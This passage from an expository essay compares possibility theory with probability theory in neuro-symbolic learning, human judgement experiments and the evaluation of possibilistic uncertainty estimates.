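| Probability, if independent | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Possibility | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both methods conclude that the digits differ. "Different" has a probability of 0.66 and a necessity of 0.7.

When the rules are certain, the most possible pair always consists of the most probable digit for each image. The most possible conclusion can therefore differ from the most probable one when several pairs lead to the same conclusion. Suppose the network assigns each of two digits a probability of 0.55 of being a 3 and 0.45 of being a 5. The most possible sum is 3 + 3 = 6. But 6 has a probability of 0.55², or about 0.30, while 8 has a probability of about 0.50, because either digit could be the 5. If the network's probabilities are accurate and the images are independent, answering 8 would be right more often.

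Rules can be uncertain, so each has two parameters, one for how certain the rule is and one for how certain its converse is. Maximums and minimums are hard to train with the usual gradient-based methods, so Baaj and Marquis turn each training example into a set of equations and solve them for the parameters. When examples are noisy, the equations can have no solution. The system then calculates the smallest change to the desired answers that would make them solvable, and can leave out examples that need too large a change. If the change is below 0.5, the correct answer still has the highest degree.

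Baaj and Marquis tested the system on adding handwritten digits and on Sudoku puzzles made from images of digits, and concluded that it was effective compared with leading neuro-symbolic systems. However, their method first trains the network on images labeled with the correct digit. In the usual version of the addition task, DeepProbLog learns only from the sums and has to work out which digit each image shows. Having these labels makes the task easier whichever theory of uncertainty a system uses, which complicates the comparison. A fair test of the reasoning would give both systems the same trained network and compare their answers and running times.

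### Do people add or take the maximum?

Possibility theory could describe human judgement well even if it doesn't make networks more accurate. Eric Raufaste, Rui da Silva Neves and Claudette Mariné tested this in four experiments, published in 2003 as *Testing the Descriptive Validity of Possibility Theory in Human Judgments of Uncertainty*. They examined judgements of possibility and necessity, and compared the possibilistic and probabilistic rules for "and" and "or". They concluded that human judgement is essentially qualitative and closer to possibility theory than to probability. They also described a qualitative rule of thumb that expert radiologists used for "and".

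Judgements about "or" distinguish probability from possibility best when the alternatives exclude each other. Suppose a radiologist assigns degrees of 0.5 and 0.3 to two such diagnoses. Her degree for "one or the other" should be 0.8 if she adds them, as in probability theory, and 0.5 if she takes the maximum, as in possibility theory. Judgements about "and" are a weaker test, because probability also allows the minimum when two findings overlap as much as they can. An answer equal to the minimum therefore contradicts only the assumption that the findings are independent.

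Other experiments have found judgements that fit neither rule. In a study that Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, one group estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States had natural causes. Another group estimated 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes. The first group's 58% is below the sum of these estimates (73%), which probability theory requires, and above their maximum (33%), which possibility theory requires. People also sometimes judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone, which both theories forbid.

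The wording of the question matters too. Someone asked how possible a diagnosis is may report only that nothing rules it out, and can reasonably give several diagnoses the highest degree. The same person might give percentages that add up to 100 when asked for the chance of each. Even if radiologists do take the maximum, this doesn't show that they diagnose better than they would by adding.

### Measuring the degrees themselves

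The scores for recognising unfamiliar images depend only on how a method ranks the images, so squaring all of DAPPr's measures of epistemic uncertainty would not change its scores. These scores therefore don't measure whether a possibility of 0.05 is too high or too low. The tests of calibration use the network's single most plausible prediction, and the tracking studies measure the error of a single best position. A possibilistic method can do well on all these measures even if its degrees of possibility are badly wrong.

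For the upper-probability reading, a more direct test would count how often the truth gets a low possibility. In Ristic's simulations, for example, the target's true position should have a possibility of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of the runs. Martin and colleagues designed their statistical methods to meet this standard, and the satellite studies checked how often different rules would miss a collision. The deep learning and tracking studies here report no such counts. They also don't test whether people make better decisions when they see a possibility and a necessity instead of a single probability.
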